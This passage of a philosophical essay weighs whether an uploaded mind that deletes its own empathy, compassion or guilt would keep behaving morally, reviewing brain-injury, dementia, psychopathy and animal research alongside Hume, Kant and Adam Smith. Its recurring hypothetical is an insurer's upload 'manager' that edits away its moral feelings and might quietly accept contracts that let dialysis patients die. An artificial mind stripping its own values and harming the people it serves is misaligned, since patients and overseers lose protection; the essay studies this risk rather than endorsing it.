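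Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) have since challenged the method in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. They showed that it amounts to picking rows from one fixed table of healthy brain connections and adding them up. With enough rows, the sum depends mostly on the table and little on the injuries. In several of the studies they re-examined, randomly placed injuries produced almost the same map as the real ones. Askham (2026) reports in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that defenders say they guard against this by checking whether a map differs from the maps for other conditions. Darby and colleagues made this check against 63 injuries that had caused other symptoms, so their result may hold, but it is still weak evidence about empathy in particular.

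Newer findings are mixed. A 2025 study compared 17 people who had offended after a brain injury with 706 people whose injuries had caused other symptoms (Kelley, 2025, *Study Finds Link Between Brain Injury and Criminal Behavior*). The offenders' injuries most often affected the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, to the orbitofrontal cortex. Filley, one of the researchers, writes in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* (2026) that other studies have linked strokes in this bundle to a loss of empathy. He adds that many people with damage there never commit a violent crime.

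*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 brain injuries that had been followed by new aggression. The larger of two groups, with 47 injuries, was connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and resembled injuries that cause disinhibition. It included 25 people who had committed crimes. The smaller group was connected to regions involved in motivation. This suggests that many of the offenders had lost some self-control, whether or not their feelings had changed. The study can't settle this independently because it used the same disputed method and 29 of its patients had already appeared in an earlier study of crime after brain injury.

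### Frontotemporal dementia

A much larger group of adults loses empathy through disease. Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes and changes a person's behaviour and personality, often while memory is still fairly good. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) pooled 14 studies of crime among people with dementia and similar diseases. On average, 52.8% of patients with the behavioural variant had done something that could count as criminal, compared with 12.3% of those with Alzheimer's disease. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, a Swedish study of 220 patients whose diagnoses were confirmed after death, found a similar gap, with 42.0% for all forms of frontotemporal dementia and 14.9% for Alzheimer's.

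Most of these patients had no criminal record before they fell ill, so decades of lawful behaviour did not prevent them from offending. But the offences were mostly minor. Schroeter and colleagues counted traffic violations, theft, indecent behaviour and urinating in public, as well as violence, and an offence like urinating in public probably reflects a loss of inhibition rather than of concern for others. In Finnish police records covering about 90,000 people with dementia, patients with the frontotemporal form offended more than the general population in the four years before diagnosis, but not afterwards. The disease cannot have restored their empathy, so the likely reasons are closer supervision and growing disability, neither of which would apply to an upload that nobody could supervise.

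Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, came closer to measuring the loss that matters. They gave 23 patients with the behavioural variant and 20 with Alzheimer's a series of choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The patient always received the money, while the shocks went either to the patient or to a stranger. All the shocks were hypothetical. The researchers then fitted each patient's choices to the formula

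ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much better or worse the patient finds the more harmful option than the other. Aversion to harm is measured by κ (kappa), which runs from 0, where only the money matters, to 1, where only the shocks matter. A patient will accept one more shock for as little as κ/(1 − κ) units of money, the amount at which ΔV is zero.

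After adjustment for age, sex and general cognitive ability, κ for harming a stranger was 0.33 lower in the frontotemporal group. A drop of that size, say from 0.60 to 0.27, would lower the price of giving a stranger one more shock from 1.50 units of money to about 0.37. Patients with a low κ also tended to have less compassion, according to relatives and others who knew them well, and to break more rules. They were not more aggressive. The researchers suggest that aggression has more to do with anger and emotional reactivity.

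This is worrying in the case of the insurer's manager, because it could do harm through choices between money and other people's suffering, much like the choices in the experiment. If it lost its aversion to harming others, it might stay calm and agree to much worse terms for patients.

But the patients were also less averse to shocks to themselves, with a κ lower by 0.32, and Phan and colleagues cite earlier findings that such patients mind losing money and smelling unpleasant odours less than other people do. So part of the effect may come from a general indifference to bad outcomes. The patients were also much worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. General mental decline is an unlikely explanation, since they and the Alzheimer's patients had similar scores on a standard cognitive test.

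### Painkillers and placebos

Experiments on healthy people avoid the problem of widespread brain damage. Some earlier studies found that paracetamol, or a dummy pill that people believed was a painkiller, reduced the empathy they reported for another person's pain. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a dummy painkiller also made people less helpful. The researchers gave one to 45 students and had another 45 wait for the same time without a pill. Each student then made 75 choices about a stranger who was supposedly due to receive six painful shocks. For each choice, the student could rest or squeeze a handgrip hard to spare the stranger one to five of the shocks. The stranger was an actor and received no shocks.

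The students who took the pill helped less often than the other group when their effort would spare the stranger a single shock, but about as often when it would spare more. When they did help, they squeezed very slightly less hard.

The pill did not clearly reduce empathy, so the experiment does not show that a sense of duty takes over from empathy when the stakes are high. The pill dulled the students' own pain, but their ratings of the stranger's pain, and of how unpleasant it was to watch, did not differ reliably from the other group's. Earlier experiments with a similar design had found differences in empathy of 0.44 to 0.76 standard deviations, while the differences here were between 0.04 and 0.15. Hartmann and colleagues did find that individual students whose own pain fell more were less bothered by the stranger's pain and helped less, but the effect was small and they had not planned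 this analysis in advance.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about permanent deletion. The pill wears off within hours and also affects the person's own pain. The students could decline to help the stranger, but they had no chance to hurt the stranger for money. The study also didn't measure guilt, so a student who felt less of the stranger's pain may still have expected to feel bad about resting.

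### Rats that avoid harming other rats

The most direct experiment on switching off an aversion to harm used rats. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020) let a rat choose between two levers that each delivered a sugar pellet, but one also gave an electric shock to a rat in the next compartment. Both males and females pressed the harmful lever less once they saw what it did. This reluctance disappeared when the researchers temporarily switched off the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the middle of the frontal lobes.

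The rats' reluctance to harm a neighbour was not very strong to begin with. *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a review, reports that it weakened when the harmful lever gave three pellets and the harmless one gave only one. The review also describes a later experiment by Hess and colleagues, in which a rat that refused to shock its neighbour got no food. Female rats gave more shocks than males. The experiment was a replication of the behaviour, not of the brain result.

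The brain result also has a simpler explanation than a loss of empathy. The rats in the lever experiment may have stopped minding unpleasant things in general, including a neighbour's squeals. In *Chronic pain induces generalized enhancement of aversion*, rats whose anterior cingulate was switched off stopped avoiding a chamber where they themselves had received a painful stimulus, and *Anterior cingulate cortex regulates pain catastrophizing-like behaviors in rats* reports the same thing. Patients with frontotemporal dementia are also less averse to shocks, both for themselves and for strangers. If a brain uses much of the same machinery to respond to harm to itself and harm to others, an upload might find it hard to delete affective empathy without also becoming careless about its own safety, and threats of punishment would then restrain it less.

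### Whether moral habits outlast the feeling

None of these cases removed only empathy or guilt. EVR also lost foresight, dementia patients lose inhibition, and the rats probably lost some of their fear of pain. Each of the other losses could cause bad behaviour by itself, so the patients' conduct probably makes the edit look more dangerous than it would be. An upload that kept its self-control and foresight would have a better chance of keeping its good habits.

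The evidence suggests that moral knowledge survives, at least in people injured as adults. It is less clear whether habit alone is enough to keep people behaving well. Most people with frontal injuries stay out of serious trouble, but many of them presumably still have much of their guilt and empathy, so their behaviour doesn't prove that it is. The dementia patients show that people who have long behaved well can stop doing so within a few years, though these patients are also losing many other mental abilities.

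Habits are also most useful in familiar situations. The insurer's manager habitually reads the rules twice before it refuses a heart operation, and it might keep doing so long after it loses guilt. But it has no habit to help it decide whether to accept a new contract that makes dialysis harder to get in a way that is easy to miss. A person often notices that something like this is wrong because it feels wrong, while the manager would have to work it out from principles it remembers.

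Even the manager's old habits would have to last a very long time, because its mind runs so fast. Reading the rules twice takes time, and there is always a backlog. One day the manager will read them once, nothing bad will happen, and it will not feel uneasy about skipping the second reading.

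## The sentimentalist case: morality depends on feeling

After the insurer's manager stops reading the rules twice, it can still explain that it used to do so because a careless refusal might kill a patient. Premise 2, that nothing left in the edited mind would restrain it as well as the moral emotions did, is plausible only if such knowledge has little influence on what the upload does. Sentimentalists have defended that view since the eighteenth century, and more recently some have supported it with studies of how psychopaths make moral judgements.

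### Hume on reason and passion

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that we can use reason to learn how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and what the facts are, including what causes what. Suppose the manager works out that a new contract would save three million dollars a year and that about twenty dialysis patients would die because of it. On Hume's view, these facts give the manager no motive to accept or reject the contract unless it cares about something, such as money or patients. If it wants the patients to live, it can use reason to see that rejecting the contract would help, but reason cannot produce that desire.

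Hume argued that moral distinctions cannot come from reason alone, because moral beliefs affect what people do and reason alone never moves anyone to act. For example, people often keep a promise because they think it would be wrong to break it. Hume accepted that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Someone with that preference would be monstrous, but he need not have made any mistake of logic or fact.

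Hume's argument does not show that the manager needs guilt, because he used "passion" broadly. He included calm desires, such as a general kindness towards other people, which we hardly feel and may mistake for reason. A manager that had deleted its guilt but still had a calm desire for its patients to live would have the kind of passion his argument requires. The argument supports premise 2 much better if the edit removes affective empathy, compassion and guilt together. Even then, the manager might keep some other desire that restrains it, such as wanting to be a fair official.

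### Learning, judging and being moved

"Morality depends on feeling" can mean that children need feelings to learn moral rules, that people need feelings to judge an act wrong, or that they need feelings to act on that judgement. These claims have different consequences for an adult upload that edits its own mind.

The claim about learning matters least, since the manager learned its morality long ago. The evidence on learning is also mixed. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with such traits do. Their reasoning may mature with age, which would mean that weak feelings slow moral learning without preventing it. Or the adults may have become better at giving acceptable answers.

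If the claim about judgement is true, the edit would immediately damage the manager's sense of right and wrong. The manager might still use the word "wrong", but only to mean things other people condemn.

If only the claim about motivation is true, the manager would still judge correctly, but its judgements would no longer motivate it. Something similar happens to ordinary people. The philosopher Michael Stocker pointed out in 1979 that tiredness, apathy and despair can stop people from wanting to do what they think worth doing. A depressed man may be sure that he ought to visit his sick mother and still not get out of bed.

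### Nichols's argument from psychopathy

The philosopher Shaun Nichols used psychopaths to argue for the claim about judgement in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002). His target was the view that human moral judgement is a product of our rational abilities. The core of his argument runs roughly as follows:

- If moral judgement came from reason, people with seriously defective moral judgement should also have some defect in their reasoning.
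- Psychopaths have defective moral judgement, because they do not properly distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention.
- Psychopaths have no defect in reasoning that would explain this.
- Psychopaths do respond unusually weakly to other people's suffering, which would explain it.
- So normal moral judgement depends on feeling, and reason alone does not produce it.

Nichols supported the third step by comparing psychopaths with other groups. Three-year-olds and autistic children may be poor at working out what other people think, yet they judge that it is wrong to hurt someone. A weak grasp of other minds therefore cannot explain why psychopaths don't make the same judgement.

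Rationalists have attacked this step in particular. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired too, and Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, concludes that the evidence is compatible with rationalism. Joyce, who is not a rationalist, disputes in *Response to Nichols and Katz* what kind of evidence could refute rationalism. This is a reasonable worry, because how people come to a belief can differ from what justifies it. For example, arithmetic doesn't depend on fear, even though many children learn their multiplication tables because they are afraid of the teacher.

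In *Norms with feeling*, Nichols (2002) proposed that moral judgment depends on both a body of rules about what is forbidden and an emotional response to some of the forbidden acts. He tested this with breaches of etiquette that are also disgusting, such as spitting at the table. If feeling makes a rule seem more than a convention, people should treat these acts like moral wrongs even though nobody gets hurt, and in his experiment they did.

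According to Metapsychology's review of *Sentimental Rules*, Nichols's later book on the theory, some acts break our moral rules but provoke little feeling. Tax evasion is one, and people do not feel that it is especially wrong. Much of the harm an insurer's manager could do is similar. For example, a clause on page 40 of a contract could delay dialysis for people in rural areas without upsetting anyone who reads it. If Nichols is right, guilt and empathy may never have protected patients much from such harms, so patients would lose less protection if the manager deleted those feelings.

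### Prinz: moral judgements as emotions

The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further than Nichols. He argues that moral judgements consist of feelings, rather than just being accompanied or caused by them. On his account, thinking that lying is wrong means having a lasting tendency to feel guilty when you lie and angry when someone else does. Prinz thinks empathy is a poor guide to morality and gives guilt and anger the central role. He argues that psychopaths' emotions are too shallow to make up such judgements, and that psychopaths also miss much of their moral education because they have little fear of punishment and don't mind much when others withdraw their love.

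If the uploaded manager deleted only its guilt, it would still get angry with a hospital that lied to its patients, but it would feel nothing about its own lies. On Prinz's account, it would keep the part of moral judgement that applies to others and lose the part that applies to itself. A powerful mind that readily condemns others but never itself could be more dangerous than one that had stopped making moral judgements.

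But it is doubtful that moral judgements are made of emotions. In *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, Eggers (2022) examined the studies that Prinz and others rely on, including those of psychopaths and patients with brain injuries, and found no compelling evidence that emotions are either necessary or sufficient for moral judgement. He adds that even if they were both, it would not follow that moral judgements consist of emotions. Similarly, if every animal with a heart has kidneys and vice versa, it does not follow that hearts are made of kidneys. Feelings might instead affect how bad a wrong seems without determining whether it is wrong.

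### Moral and conventional wrongs

The evidence for the defect that Nichols attributed to psychopaths comes from a test that psychologists first used with children. As *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) explains, the tester describes something naughty and asks whether it would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class would then be fine, but that hitting someone or pulling their hair would still be wrong. Rules about talking in class are conventional because an authority can change them, whereas rules against hitting are moral because an authority can't.

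The distinction matters a great deal for anyone with power. The insurer might require hospitals to submit claims on a blue form and forbid its staff to lie to patients about what it covers. If the manager abolished the rule about the form, using a white one would no longer be wrong. But if the manager couldn't tell the two rules apart, it might believe it could also make lying to patients acceptable by changing the staff handbook.

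In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair gave the test to offenders in English institutions. He asked them whether various acts were permissible, how serious they were, and whether they would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed them. Only the non-psychopathic offenders made the distinction. Blair argued that psychopaths do not feel others' distress, and so don't see why suffering counts against an act even if the rules allow it.

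However, Levy notes that the sample was small and that the psychopaths' mistakes were surprising. They tended to say that no transgression would be acceptable, no matter who allowed it, rather than treating hitting as a breach of etiquette. A prisoner who hopes for release has an obvious reason to condemn everything on the list, so these men may only have been trying to make a good impression.

Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the test, designed to limit strategic answers of this kind. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. IQ and some components of the psychopathy score explained part of the variation, so the study does not rule out some effect of particular traits. But it removes most of the support for the second step in Nichols's argument. Aharoni and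 colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

### Moral dilemmas and moral reasoning

Researchers have also used two other kinds of test. In sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley case that Koenigs and colleagues gave to patients with brain damage, people decide whether to harm one person to save several. Tests of moral reasoning, which follow the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, score the reasons people give for their answers. One asks whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. People score low if they mostly appeal to self-interest and high if they appeal to general principles such as human rights, whether or not they think he should steal it.

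Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of these tests with 4,376 participants. People with stronger psychopathic traits were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person for several (correlation 0.16) and reasoned slightly less well on Kohlberg's scale (correlation 0.10). When the researchers analysed the reasoning tests alone, chance could explain the second result (p = 0.11). If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.16 means about 55% of people with above-average psychopathy would be more willing than average to make the sacrifice.

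Even these figures may be too high. The average correlation across both kinds of test was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the only two samples of adolescents, those with more psychopathic traits gave more typical answers than their peers (r = −0.22), which conflicts with the report of broad abnormalities in young offenders.

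Marshall and colleagues separately pooled studies, covering 4,294 people, that asked participants which considerations matter to them when they decide whether something is wrong. Those with more psychopathic traits put less weight on whether an act harms someone (r = −0.26) and on whether it is fair (r = −0.17). The correlation for loyalty to one's group was close to zero. The correlations are still modest, but these questions come closer to measuring what people care about, and they produced a stronger result than the tests of moral reasoning.

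One study in the meta-analysis has become closely associated with the idea that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. In 2010 Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, for instance by flipping a switch, than with their own hands. The psychopaths' answers did not differ reliably from those of the other groups. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand moral distinctions and lack only the concern needed to act on them.

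The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion. With 14 psychopaths, it would probably have missed anything but a large difference. It also didn't measure how much the men cared about doing right. The researchers inferred the psychopaths' lack of concern from their crimes and from what is generally known about psychopathy. The men also answered the question "Would you do it?", which is about conduct as much as about right and wrong. A man may say he wouldn't push a stranger off a bridge because he thinks it is wrong, or only because he doesn't want to go back to prison.

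### Consequences and norms

A more basic flaw of sacrificial dilemmas is that people who approve of the sacrifice may care about those it saves or may just not mind killing. A correlation between psychopathy and "utilitarian" answers, those that favour the greater good, is therefore weak evidence about either motive. The same flaw limits what the dilemmas can show about patients with brain damage.

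A newer method, the CNI model, separates them by giving people several versions of each dilemma. In some versions a moral norm forbids the act and in others it requires the act, and the act may do more good than harm or more harm than good. The pattern of answers gives estimates of three probabilities. C is the probability that the consequences decide the answer, and N is the probability that the norm decides it if the consequences do not. I is the probability that a person chooses to do nothing if neither consequences nor norms decide. In the classic dilemma, where a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the probability that someone acts is

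P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a conscientious woman has C = 0.3, N = 0.6 and I = 0.5, and a callous man has C = 0.2, N = 0.1 and the same I. If the forbidden act would do more good than harm, she would act with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44, and he would act with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.56. He looks more utilitarian, although he cares less about the consequences. But he is also more likely to act when the act would do more harm than good. The first term then drops out, so his probability of acting is 0.36 and hers is 0.14.

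Real results resemble this example. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* (2021) applied the model to 443 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms, but not reliably more or less sensitive to consequences. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) pooled the available studies of psychopathy that used the model and found correlations of −0.45 for sensitivity to norms and −0.15 for sensitivity to consequences. On the bell-curve assumption, about 65% of people with above-average psychopathy would be less sensitive to norms than the average person. The link with norms is much stronger than the one Marshall and colleagues found with the older tests.

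The 2021 study linked the insensitivity to norms specifically to the interpersonal and affective facets of psychopathy (Factor 1). These traits hardly predict violence among prisoners, perhaps because someone who takes norms lightly but controls himself has little reason to be violent, though he may have many reasons to cheat. Gawronski and Ng also report four studies in which people with more compassion were more sensitive to norms but not reliably more sensitive to consequences. This counts against the argument that an upload without moral emotions would simply become better at weighing outcomes, because people who are low in feeling seem to give less weight to moral rules without giving more weight to the greater good.

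The CNI studies rely mostly on volunteers recruited online, who describe their own personalities and answer questions about imaginary cases. Some of them may hardly have read the questions. Random answers would lower both C and N and tend to raise psychopathy scores, because most people who answer honestly score low. Part of the correlation could therefore come from carelessness, though this would not easily explain why N was so much more affected than C.

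These results might mean that callous people don't know what society considers wrong, or that they know but have different standards. *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments* (2021) tested both explanations by asking some participants whether an act was acceptable to them and others whether society would find it acceptable. If callous people only had different standards, psychopathic traits should have made no difference to answers about society. Both explanations were partly true for moral norms. The slogan that psychopaths know but don't care is therefore a little too simple, because people with these traits also seem to misjudge what others consider wrong.

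### Where feeling still affects judgement

A lack of feeling may distort moral judgement most when the harm is itself a feeling. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, asked 40 people how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone, including threats such as "You better watch your back". People with more psychopathic traits found it more acceptable to frighten others (r = 0.35). On a separate questionnaire, they did not reliably consider physical harm less important (r = −0.13). Two further small studies supported this contrast. Cardinale and Marsh quote an imprisoned sex offender who could not see what was so bad about frightening his victims: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

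This man seems to have lacked information that other people get from their own fear. The manager would be better off, because it would still be able to feel fear, or would at least remember it. But it might lose the unpleasant jolt that normally comes with the thought of frightening a widow. In *Psychopathic traits predict moral judgements in five moral domains*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured something like this jolt in 225 students and 219 detainees. How unpleasant the participants found moral violations statistically explained part of the relation between their psychopathic traits and their moral judgements. The data cannot show whether the unpleasantness or the judgement came first, though, since people may also find an act unpleasant because they already think it wrong.

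Larsen, who has since dismissed psychopathy as a zombie idea, suggested in an earlier paper that researchers had been testing the wrong prediction. They had assumed that psychopaths have no emotions and so should be unable to make moral judgements. If psychopaths instead have weaker emotions, their judgements should differ from other people's by degree. The modest correlations fit this well, but they would also fit the view that feeling contributes only a little to judgement. If an upload set its feelings to zero, its moral judgement might get much worse on Larsen's view, but would hardly change on the other.

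### Knowing without caring

The evidence that weakened Nichols's argument about judgement could still support the claim about motivation. If psychopaths can tell right from wrong and do wrong anyway, knowledge alone isn't enough to restrain them. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) tried to separate judgement from choice by asking 102 students whether it was acceptable to harm one person for the sake of others and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, more often said they would, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable.

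Later work suggests that the gap between judging and choosing is less clear-cut. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of criminal offenders, found no meaningful relation between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions, because different facets of psychopathy were related to those decisions in opposite directions. Gawronski and Ng report that psychopathic traits go with weaker sensitivity to norms in both judgements and choices. They also found that people in general are somewhat less sensitive to norms when they say what they would do than when they say what is acceptable, so some gap is normal.

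The philosopher Chris Zarpentine uses psychopaths to argue that a mind could be fully rational and still not care about morality. He is arguing against Michael Smith, who holds that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or irrational. Smith thinks we have reason to do what we would all want if we had no false beliefs, knew all the relevant facts and had thought through our desires until they fitted together. Zarpentine replies that some psychopaths seem to meet this standard of rationality without coming to want what the rest of us want. Smith could call the psychopath arrogant for preferring his own opinion to nearly everybody else's. But Smith admits that nobody has shown that fully rational people would agree, so Zarpentine argues that the psychopath has grounds to doubt that they would.

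Zarpentine's argument relies on Blair's finding, which has not held up well. Many actual psychopaths are also impulsive and careless about their own future, which makes them poor examples of perfect rationality. The edited manager would be a better example, because it would keep its intelligence, its self-control and everything it knew about right and wrong. If Smith is right, it would still be drawn towards decent behaviour, or its thinking would contain a mistake that it could in principle discover.

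Feeling therefore seems to matter more for caring about what is wrong than for knowing it. This makes premise 2 fairly plausible if the manager deletes affective empathy, compassion and guilt together, but much less plausible if it deletes guilt alone. Either version of the manager could probably explain why signing the dialysis contract would be wrong. The version that kept its compassion would also have its own reason not to sign, because it would still want those twenty people to live. The other version would need the explanation itself to motivate it to refuse.

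## The rationalist case: reason can sustain morality

Rationalists think that understanding why the dialysis contract is wrong could be enough to make the manager refuse it. If they are right, premise 2 is false, because the edited mind would keep a restraint that depends on neither compassion nor guilt.

### Kant's cold philanthropist

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), describes a man who helps people in distress because he enjoys making them happy. When grief leaves him unmoved by other people's troubles, he still helps them because he thinks it is his duty. Kant also imagines an honest man who is naturally cold and indifferent to others' suffering. This man can help from duty too, and Kant thinks that doing so gives his character a higher worth than a kind temperament could.

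Moral worth makes no difference to a dialysis patient, but Kant also says in his preface that motives other than duty are unreliable, producing right actions only now and then and wrong ones more often. For example, a merchant may charge a child the same price as everyone else because fair dealing is good for business. Presumably he would stop if cheating became more profitable. Sympathy is also unreliable, because grief can extinguish it.

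Kant's test of what duty requires is whether you could will that everybody act on the principle you are about to act on. Suppose a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he won't. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises and he would gain nothing by making one. Even without any feeling for the patients, the manager could apply the same test to a contract that hides an exclusion on page 40. The trick works only because patients trust contracts, and they would stop trusting them if every insurer did the same.

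An upload might judge an act wrong and still do it. Kant thinks respect for the moral law moves us to obey it, and he admits that respect is a feeling. He thinks it differs from fear and desire because we produce it in ourselves by reasoning. He later adds, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, that people can be under obligation only if they have certain natural capacities for feeling. These include "moral feeling", which is pleasure or displeasure at the thought that one's own action keeps or breaks the law of duty. Kant says a person without any of it would be "morally dead".

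Displeasure at having broken the law of duty is very close to guilt, so the cold philanthropist could still feel a moral emotion despite having little sympathy. He resembles a manager that has deleted affective empathy and compassion but kept its guilt. On Hume's view, losing compassion would be more serious, because compassion supplies the desire for patients to live. Kant might worry more about losing guilt, although his list of necessary capacities also includes love of one's neighbour.

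Kant would probably have objected to either edit. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, quotes Kant's claim that we have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion, and so should seek out the poor and not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons. Kant's reason is that compassion can get people to do what the thought of duty alone might not, which is close to conceding premise 2 for ordinary human beings.

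### Adam Smith on conscience

The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith doubted that sympathy could restrain anyone who had much to gain. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* he imagines an earthquake swallowing China. A humane man in Europe would say how sorry he was, reflect on the uncertainty of life and go back to his business. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake all night. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save the finger.

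Adam Smith concludes that "reason, principle, conscience" stop a man from sacrificing strangers to spare himself a small injury, rather than "that feeble spark of benevolence". He pictures them as an impartial spectator inside us who reminds us that we are no better than anyone else. Nearly all the people the manager insures are strangers to it. If Smith is right, its sympathy never protected most of them much, and they would lose little if that sympathy disappeared.

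However, Smith did not think that conscience works by reasoning alone. He calls the motive "a stronger love", the love of what is honourable and of the dignity of our own characters. He says any honest man dreads the inward disgrace of wronging someone more than he dreads the worst external misfortune. This dread resembles anticipated guilt, mixed with shame. A manager that had deleted its guilt might know exactly what the impartial spectator would think of the contract and not care.

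### What modern rationalists claim

Modern rationalists mostly argue about how moral judgement is connected to motivation. Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* sets out the view that anyone who judges an act wrong is necessarily motivated not to do it. Stocker's cases of apathy and despair count against this view. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that patients with ventromedial brain damage do too, because they seem to keep their moral beliefs but lose the inclination to act on them. Michael Smith's weaker view allows for these cases, because it holds only that people whose moral judgements don't motivate them are irrational.

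He argues roughly as follows. If I judge that I should not sign the contract, I believe I would want myself not to sign if I knew all the facts and had thought my desires through. If I believe this but have no desire not to sign, my desires conflict with my own view of what I would want on reflection. I am then irrational by my own standards, like someone who is convinced he has good reason to see a dentist but has no desire to go.

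Even if Michael Smith is right, the manager might sign the contract. His claim allows for the manager being irrational, and this kind of irrationality need not make it any worse at planning. It could run a profitable insurer for centuries of its own time with desires that don't fit its moral beliefs. It could also remove the conflict by persuading itself that the contract is acceptable.

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that reasoning can widen a person's concern. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argued that people who live in groups have to justify their conduct to each other with reasons a disinterested person could accept, because "it benefits me" persuades nobody else. To be consistent, someone who admits that a neighbour's suffering counts must then find a relevant difference before dismissing a foreigner's. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, since people who step onto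 it cannot know in advance how far it will carry them.

This could explain how a manager that cares about one patient comes to care about all of them, but it does less to explain why a manager that cares about none should start. Such a manager could consistently hold that its own losses give it reasons and other people's do not, as long as it accepted that everyone else may be equally selfish. It would also face less pressure to justify itself if nobody could do anything about its decisions.

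Kant's argument for a duty to help others faces a similar difficulty. He reasons that each of us wants help when we need it, so we cannot consistently adopt a principle of never helping anyone. But a mind that rarely needed help might accept a world where nobody gave any. A Kantian could reply that no mind is that self-sufficient, since even the manager depends on engineers and a power supply.

### Whether psychopaths reason badly

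Nichols argued against rationalism on the assumption that psychopaths reason normally, which Maibom and Kennett deny. According to Wonderly, Maibom points out that psychopaths are impulsive, overrate their abilities and are slow to change course when something goes wrong. People with these faults often fail to take the steps their aims require, and may not foresee where their actions will lead or what would follow if everyone acted as they do. Kennett adds that psychopaths rarely stick to an aim. One might decide to become a professional athlete and, later the same day, a doctor, without the training for either career or any plan to get it.

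Wonderly illustrates this with a case from Hare. A man on his way to a party stopped to buy beer and realised he had forgotten his wallet. He didn't want to walk back for it, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. Kennett and her co-author Steve Matthews call this stupid as well as immoral, which seems right, since he risked prison to avoid walking back.

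Maibom also argues that rationalists can accept part of the sentimentalist explanation. If psychopaths learn little from punishment because they feel little fear, then fear would matter to moral education, but only because it helps people learn from experience, which is a rational ability. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti, however, doubt that the learning experiments reveal a failure of reason. They think psychopaths may just not notice some information and so not know what would achieve their aims.

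The meta-analysis *Executive functions in psychopathy* gives a rough idea of how large the problem is. The table shows how psychopathic traits were associated with performance on several kinds of mental task, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean worse performance.

| Task | Psychopathy overall | Interpersonal and affective traits | Lifestyle and antisocial traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
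| Holding back a response | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Planning | −0.50 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.12 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| Keeping information in mind | −0.13 | +0.02 | −0.24 |

If scores follow bell curves, a gap of 0.23 means that a randomly chosen psychopathic person would do worse than a randomly chosen non-psychopathic person about 56% of the time. For planning, the figure is about 64%, but the researchers found signs of publication bias there, so the true gap is probably smaller. These deficits are modest, and as Wonderly observes, rationalists who blame psychopaths' moral failings on poor reasoning need to explain why those failings seem so much more severe than the reasoning deficits.

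The deficits also correlate mainly with impulsive and antisocial traits, which the manager would not acquire. This division was less clear in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist or similar scales, where Factor 1 correlated with worse planning (d = −0.39), though that figure comes from only three studies. Other questionnaires put more emphasis on boldness, which correlates with slightly better performance and may hide a deficit in people who are merely cold. But the researchers also analyzed meanness separately, and it had almost no relation to overall performance (d = −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.26 to 0.15). Meanness included scores for coldheartedness and is the closest match to the edit.

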